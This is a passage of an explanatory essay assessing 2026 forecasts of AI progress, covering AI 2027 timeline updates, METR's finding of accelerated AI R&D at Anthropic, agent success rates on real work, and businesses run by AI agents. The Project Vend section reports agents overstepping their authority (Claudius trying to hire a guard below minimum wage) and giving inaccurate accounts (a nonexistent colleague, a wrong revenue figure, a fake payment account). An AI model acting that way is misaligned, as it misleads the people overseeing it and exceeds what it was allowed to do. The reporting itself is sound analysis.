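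The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. They said coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Claude Code had reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that AI would soon automate AI research.

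Lifland pushed his forecast back by about two years and then brought it forward by about a year and a half. It ended close to his original date, though the milestone had become slightly easier. The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 seems to have changed his mind twice without doing much to resolve when the milestone will be reached.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating them, one from revenue and one from uplift. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI makes possible, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra work doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The number of doublings still needed is

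log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2,

which takes about 21 months and leads to May 2028. The full model brings the date forward because it has the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the coding.

This calculation depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible uplift is roughly 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026.

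| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder, at five months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median for some of the heaviest Claude Code users and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) recommended that the company's surveys use a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

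Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates, as did the pace of *AI 2027*. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

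### Objections to the grades

The authors grade themselves, and on uplift they compare their 2025 guess with their own guess about the present. A reader of the February review also complained that the authors had corrected OpenBrain's predicted lead over its rivals from 3–9 months to 0–2 months without naming the company they thought was ahead. The authors did publish the spreadsheet behind their grades, report both versions of the time-horizon result and list their misses. Another reader, who had reviewed the scenario in November 2025, would have put its accuracy at 75–80%, higher than the project's 65%. But nobody seems to have regraded all the predictions independently.

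Critics also question whether uplift and revenue measure the right thing. One commenter on the August update on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that however much AI speeds up programmers, it might still produce nothing without them. An author replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. The commenter still disagreed, saying that a programmer who plans a component and asks AI to write it is doing something quite different from a manager who only describes what the software should do.

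The commenter has the better argument about autonomy. An agent that lets a shop manager order stock ten times faster may still fail to order it without her. The reply would be convincing if uplift came mainly from agents finishing whole jobs, but it also rises when agents help people with parts of them.

Revenue has a similar weakness. Commenters pointed out that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works alone, and that competition can hold revenue down even when AI improves. The authors accept that revenue depends on more than capability, but they use it because it is a decent sign of how much customers value AI. They give uplift the most weight.

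Another problem with the date formula is that it assumes a constant pace. For an AI pace of 65% of the scenario's until the start of 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in December 2027 if that pace continued, April 2027 if it rose to 100%, and July 2028 if it fell to 50%. In February, the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this moved the start of the scenario's final phase, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, from late 2027 to mid-2028. AI that speeds up AI research would move the date earlier.

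### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR looked for that effect inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

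The estimate rests partly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores on the capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

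Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Staff used AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that Anthropic's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, since respondents put in little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. METR also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

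Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. METR took no payment, and it contradicted the company by concluding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

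The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, claimed that the result puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised its speed to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old rate, which is about on schedule. The scenario's figure covers only research on software, though, while METR's covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If computing power contributed as much as before, software research must have sped up by more than the total, which supports Mowshowitz. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would turn the 1.8 into anything from about 1.2 to 2.6, and the scenario could be well ahead of reality or well behind it.

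The result is stronger evidence against forecasters who expected little acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected much, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

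## Forecasts of AI agents in the workforce and results on real work

Leaders of technology companies have predicted, often for a specific year, that agents would work like employees or write nearly all software. Most of those deadlines have passed, but Anthropic's staff still use AI mostly as an assistant.

### Six forecasts by company leaders

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made the first forecast below in his essay *Reflections* and announced the last as a company goal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made his on Joe Rogan's podcast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made both of his at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Marc Benioff's forecast comes from Salesforce's announcement of Agentforce, its product for building agents.

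| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Right about programming; little sign of changed output in most companies |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI that can "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
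| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, according to Amodei; false at Google |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed at Google, and probably at Anthropic |
| Benioff, September 2024 | "One billion agents with Agentforce" | End of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

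None of these forecasts gave a probability, so a grader can only mark them as hits or misses. The result depends mostly on where a forecast has to hold, and how much work the agents have to do, for it to count as a hit.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Unless the two figures count different things, it's hard to believe that Anthropic's share had reached 90% seven months earlier. Google reported that AI generated more than 30% of its new code in April 2025, about half that autumn and 75% in April 2026. Amodei had set a deadline at most six months away, and Google was still short of 90% seven months after it passed.

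The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of autonomy. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and now has AI write another 900, which she specifies and checks, AI writes 90% of the code but she has no less work to do. Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do.

Agents did join the workforce in 2025 if programming counts, since many companies were already paying for coding agents such as Claude Code. Altman's first sentence also has agents materially changing what companies produce, which is much harder to achieve. A grader as strict as Luu wouldn't score the sentence at all, because Altman wrote only that this "may" happen.

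Whether Zuckerberg's forecast was right depends on what a mid-level engineer does. A mid-level engineer writes code to a specification, which agents could often do by the end of 2025, but also notices when the specification is wrong. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Some later evidence supports his forecast. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. All but one chose the new model. However, this was nearly a year after Zuckerberg's deadline, and the researchers were choosing an assistant to direct rather than hiring a colleague.

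Benioff's forecast failed on almost any definition. By December 2025, Salesforce had closed about 18,500 Agentforce deals, roughly half of them paid. To reach a billion, each deal would have had to produce

1,000,000,000 ÷ 18,500 ≈ 54,000 agents.

Only a count that treated every conversation with a customer as a new agent could bring the figure anywhere near that.

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had finished building its research intern. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system can meet it while failing most of its longer tasks. A month later, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

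At least three of the six forecasts could count as correct if they only had to hold somewhere: agents joining the workforce, AI writing 90% of code, and the research intern. If they had to hold for companies in general, only the research intern forecast would count as correct, and it was never about companies in general.

### Adoption, profits and revenue

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. New agents may need more than a year to pay for themselves, so this doesn't show that they never will. It does count against the second half of Altman's forecast, which predicted a material change, a much harder test to meet than "any effect".

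In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That share includes firms whose only use of AI is drafting emails with a chatbot, so the share using agents must be lower.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than adoption. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Revenue grew 3.5-fold while the share of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth. Consumers and foreign customers explain some of the difference. Anthropic's accounting also makes its sales look larger, because it records the full price of sales through cloud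 platforms, while OpenAI records only its own share. Even so, much of the growth probably came from existing customers using far more AI.

One explanation You and Bye consider is that coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, Altman was right about the year, at least for programmers, though the change came only a few weeks before the year ended.

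### METR's trial with software developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saved developers time. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

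METR asked the developers beforehand how much time AI would save them, and put the same question to outside experts. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, their answers and the result were:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
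| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The 95% interval for the measured time was 102 to 139 minutes. All three groups had expected AI to speed up the work, but it slowed it down. Forecasts by the experts outside the trial were further off than those by the people doing the work.

Just after finishing the tasks, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, and that estimate may be the most useful number in the study. The same doubt about self-reported savings applies to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR, which was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Their tools are far better than those of early 2025, but the trial gives no reason to think that people can judge how much time they are saving.

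The result doesn't apply to all programmers. These developers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The sample was also small, at 16 people.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Chance could explain either result, since both intervals include zero. Kokotajlo took his lowest plausible uplift, 1.04, from the 4% saving.

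METR thinks AI saved more time than the study measured. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helped most on those tasks. This reluctance suggests that developers found the tools valuable, though the first trial gives reason to doubt their estimates of how valuable.

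### Success rates inside OpenAI

These trials measured people working with AI. The best data on agents working alone on real tasks come from AI companies, which can study their own researchers' requests.

In its September post, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The chart left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rate in either direction, depending on whether failures are harder to recognise than successes.

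A second post, in November, was also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and gave success rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates behind those averages varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*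 lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. More than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to an expert who checks its work and tries again.

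People still supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited humans with every central idea they named. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. In the September data, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents produced.

### Estimating OpenAI's time horizons

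The March and October figures are enough for a rough calculation of time horizons on OpenAI's real tasks. METR's logistic curve can be rewritten as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t),

where p is the success rate, t the human time and h the 50% horizon. Suppose that the typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. For October, the left-hand side is −0.16 for the shorter range and −0.62 for the longer one, which is twice as long. This gives

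β = (0.62 − 0.16) ÷ ln 2 = 0.66,

h = 2.8 × e^(−0.16 ÷ 0.66) = 2.2 hours,

80% horizon = 2.2 hours ÷ 4^(1/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes.

Repeating the calculation for March shows how the two horizons changed over seven months:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled about as fast as in METR's benchmark trend, where the doubling time is three to seven months depending on the period. The 80% horizon barely changed, but that result is fragile because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If the October success rate on longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes, and at 36% it would have been 13 minutes. These four percentages alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the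 80% horizon grew quickly or not at all.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI that could do hour-long test tasks hadn't automated more everyday work, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. The technology writer Ramez Naam has since tried to measure the gap in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using OpenAI's success rates and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

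For the OpenAI figure, Naam raised the success rates to avoid counting failures against the model when they came from ambiguous or impossible requests or broken tools. The rough calculation above also gave 16 minutes, but without any adjustment, so the match is partly luck.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam projected 80% horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The projections are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Multiplying back gives the projected horizons:

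33 × 16 minutes ≈ 8.8 hours,

41 × 9 minutes ≈ 6.2 hours.

Nobody has measured either. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of about 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so more than half of the 33-fold ratio comes from extending the benchmark trend beyond the measurements. The extension is reasonable because the agents OpenAI used in October were probably better than Mythos Preview, but it makes the ratio less certain.

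Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

### How much of the gap is real

Much of it may come from whose time each side counts. METR's task lengths come from people new to the code, who took 5–18 times as long as its maintainers in one small experiment. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that the bias can run the other way too, since someone who lacked the relevant specialist skill would have been slower still. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own code, Naam's ratios have to shrink by the same factor:

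| Outsiders take | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as long | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 times as long | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 18 times as long | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold and replies that his ratios, 33 and 41, are larger than that. But dividing them by ten would leave a gap of about three or four times, which is roughly two doublings, or seven to nine months of progress at METR's rate since 2023. That would be a much smaller failure than the original ratios suggest. The weak point of this defence is that an AI system estimated OpenAI's task times, and the posts don't establish whether it had an insider or an outsider in mind. If it pictured an outsider, the ratios don't need correcting.

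Changes in the mix of tasks that researchers give agents could make progress look faster as easily as slower. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Harder work could hide the models' improvement, which is one possible defense of the benchmarks. But the September post also shows especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work at which agents succeed most often. Suppose half of all requests are for monitoring, with 79% success, and half are for serving code, with 25%. The overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of requests, the rate rises to 65.5% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of its reported gains.

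Unclear requests affect the horizon estimate more at high success rates. If a tenth of all requests were impossible for anyone, the October success rates on the possible ones would be 51% and 39%, and the same calculation as before would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, and the benchmark projection of 8.8 hours would still be 12 times as long. Adding a tenfold correction for outsiders would nearly close that gap, but the one-fifth share and the tenfold correction are both generous assumptions.

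The comparison also depends on the success rate used. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least four times its 80% horizon. Applying that ratio to the projected 8.8 hours gives a 50% horizon of about 35 hours, 16 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. The gap at 50% is therefore about half the one Naam reports at 80%. Real work seems to reduce an agent's reliability on short tasks more than it reduces the length of the tasks it can sometimes complete.

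The messiness of real work probably explains some of the remaining gap. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as a changing environment. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in their study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now well over a year old, but current models still have more trouble with tasks that lack a clear test of success.

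Google's shorter horizon may also partly reflect its model. Before the release, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work, according to people with direct access to the project. Google denied that the model was underperforming at coding, and another employee said it handled messy, real-world coding tasks without difficulty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. In the same month, METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may use different measures, or Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

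Naam is right that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of work that a company can hand over to an agent. The evidence is weaker for his claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmark trend. The claim holds for the 80% horizon over four months at one company, whose mix of tasks was changing, but the 50% horizon at the same company seems to have kept pace with METR's trend. For deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, the 80% horizon matters more, or a stricter one that neither company has published.

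### Complete freelance projects

OpenAI's researchers give agents parts of larger projects in a field where agents are strongest. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on whole projects from other kinds of computer work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $630. Human reviewers compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

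At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month, did so for 9 (3.75%). Both results predate the models behind OpenAI's October 2026 figures, so current agents may do considerably better.

They do allow a fair test of whether time horizons carry over to other work, because METR measured Opus 4.5 too. With its 50% horizon of 320 minutes and the typical β of 0.86, its chance of success on a software task as long as the median freelance project would be

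1 ÷ (1 + (690 ÷ 320)^0.86) ≈ 34%.

Its actual success rate across the projects was 3.75%, about a ninth of that. Part of the shortfall comes from the longest projects, which pull the average down, but the median project is far above 3.75% on METR's curve. The larger reason is probably the kind of work. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it has much more trouble noticing that a chair in a 3D model has changed shape between two views.

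Reviewers most often rejected the agents' work because it was incomplete or of poor quality. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, or a video that lasted a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes. The few projects they completed were mostly audio editing, image creation, writing and simple data displays. The index measures whether a client could have hired the agent instead of a freelancer. A draft that a designer could finish in an hour gets no credit, so the index is a poor measure of how much time agents save freelancers.

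## Businesses run by AI agents

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, such as the stock it ordered, the discounts it promised and the clerk it hired, whereas a freelance project ends when the client accepts the work. Since 2025, agents have managed office vending machines, a shop and a café. Andon Labs set up nearly all of these trials. They are small, but most have profit or loss figures that can be compared with two well-known forecasts.

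### Two forecasts about money

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023 judging AI by whether it can turn $100,000 into $1 million. His book *The Coming Wave* offers this as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation (Fortune, 2023). The AI would have to find an opportunity in online retail, design a product and find a manufacturer, according to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. Suleyman calls an AI that can reach such complex goals with little human help "artificial capable intelligence".

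Reports differ on what would count as passing. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes a profit of $1 million, which would leave the AI with $1.1 million, while others describe a final sum of $1 million. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned website that tracks predictions, quotes Suleyman as giving the AI a few months and expecting success within five years, which puts the deadline in 2028. In January 2026 he still called the test the next big milestone to watch for, and he had added that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

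Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter article based on an interview with him, claims that AI is already passing the test. None of the trials below supports that. The closest comparison is Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, because its agent Luna also started with $100,000. The shop had $60,000 five months after it opened.

The Decoder also reports a shorter-term forecast that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, by about the middle of 2025. By then an agent had sold snacks in Anthropic's office, at a loss. By December 2025 another agent was designing T-shirts and selling many of its products at a decent profit, though with a great deal of human support. The forecast could be considered half a year late if that support is allowed, but on a strict reading of "autonomously" it has not yet come true.

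In 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 70–80% probability that the first billion-dollar company with a single employee would appear in 2026, according to Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026). The article, published in October, describes the idea as right in direction but not yet literally true. If no such company appears by the end of December, a few weeks from now, his Brier score will be between 0.49 and 0.64.

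| Company | People | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Broca's tools for entrepreneurs | 1 | Up to $10 million in revenue expected for 2026 |
| Base44, an app builder | Built by 1 | Sold for $80 million six months after launch |
| Midjourney, an image generator | About 107 | $500 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Cursor, a code editor | 50 to 300 | Over $2 billion in annualised revenue |

Broca's company would be worth a billion dollars only if a buyer paid 100 times its yearly revenue. It was also less than a year old when Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) described it. Exame reports that founders who start alone typically hire their first employee after 399 days, so some of today's one-person companies are just too young to have hired anyone. The predicted direction does look right, since the number of one-person businesses on the payment platform Stripe with more than $10 million in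 yearly revenue nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. But in Khaleej Times' *How AI could turn small teams into billion-dollar businesses* (2026), Avinav Nigam, who founded a company of about 400 people, called a one-person billion-dollar company "still a stretch", though he thought ten people were already doing the work of a hundred.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence of autonomy. Broca's AI answers emails, writes code and issues refunds, but he makes the decisions alone and likes it that way. The forecast could also come true without anyone noticing, because a private company usually gets a public valuation only when it raises money or someone buys it, and a founder with no staff to pay may need neither.

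### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, each agent runs a business without a human founder, and its instructions include a warning that nobody will help. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash, and it has tools for notes and reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

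The Andon Labs leaderboard gave these average balances in September 2026:

| Model, in order of release within each company | Final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |

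(Vending Times gave the figure of $11,182 for a competition between agents, but it matches Opus 5's score in this solo version and probably comes from there.)

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money 31-fold. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use matters for any long job, because an agent that loses track partway through can't finish it.

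Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores, which rise by $822 a month. Starting from Opus 4.6, released in February, the line would put a model released in early September at

$8,018 + 6.9 × $822 ≈ $13,700.

Astra earned about 13% more than that. The fit presumably includes Astra, so this isn't an out-of-sample test. The fit is also less impressive than its R² of 0.95 suggests, because the series includes only records and so can never fall. Results for individual releases are much less regular. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 is far smaller than either margin, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored slightly below its predecessor.

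Extending the line is a reasonable way to guess the next record, and gives about $20,400 by March 2027. Andon Labs also uses such lines to predict that Chinese models, now about 111 days behind Western ones, will catch up in October 2027.

The simulation can't predict when an agent will reach Suleyman's milestone. At $822 a month, the balance would take another century to reach $1 million, but that isn't a sensible forecast because the rate reflects only how much one vending machine can sell. The simulation also doesn't show when an agent could run a real shop, since it has no employees, landlord or customers who try to trick the manager for fun. It does include dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, which Andon Labs added after seeing such problems with its real machines.

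### Project Vend

The first real trial began in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to sell, at what price and when to reorder. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Andon Labs staff still restocked the fridge, for an hourly fee, and also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing. None of Claudius's emails reached anyone outside the experiment.

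Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, started taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it, and refused orders for harmful items. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and kept charging $3 for cola that staff could get free from the fridge next to it. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

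On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after attributing its behaviour to an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claudius to run one. But Anthropic thought that better instructions and business software could fix most of the failures, that models were improving anyway, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". The forecast about middle managers has no date, so nobody can score it. Anthropic later tested whether the failures could be fixed.

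A second report titled *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, covers the later phase. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser, payment links for collecting money before ordering, and an inventory list showing what each item had cost. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

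Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures. The agent now had to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer, which led to higher prices, longer waits and fewer promises it couldn't keep. A second agent, Clothius, made custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit.

A third agent, the chief executive Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price, while discounts gave up only part of it. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message to Claudius, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Cash and Claudius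 also spent some nights messaging each other about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots.

People rescued the business at least three times:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans onion futures.
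- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone.
- During a vote on the chief executive's name, staff persuaded Claudius that one of them had been elected to the job, and the project's overseers had to take control back.

Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that a person would check every purchase. The later phase is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle ordinary customers at a profit, but only when a person controls payments.

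### The Wall Street Journal's machine

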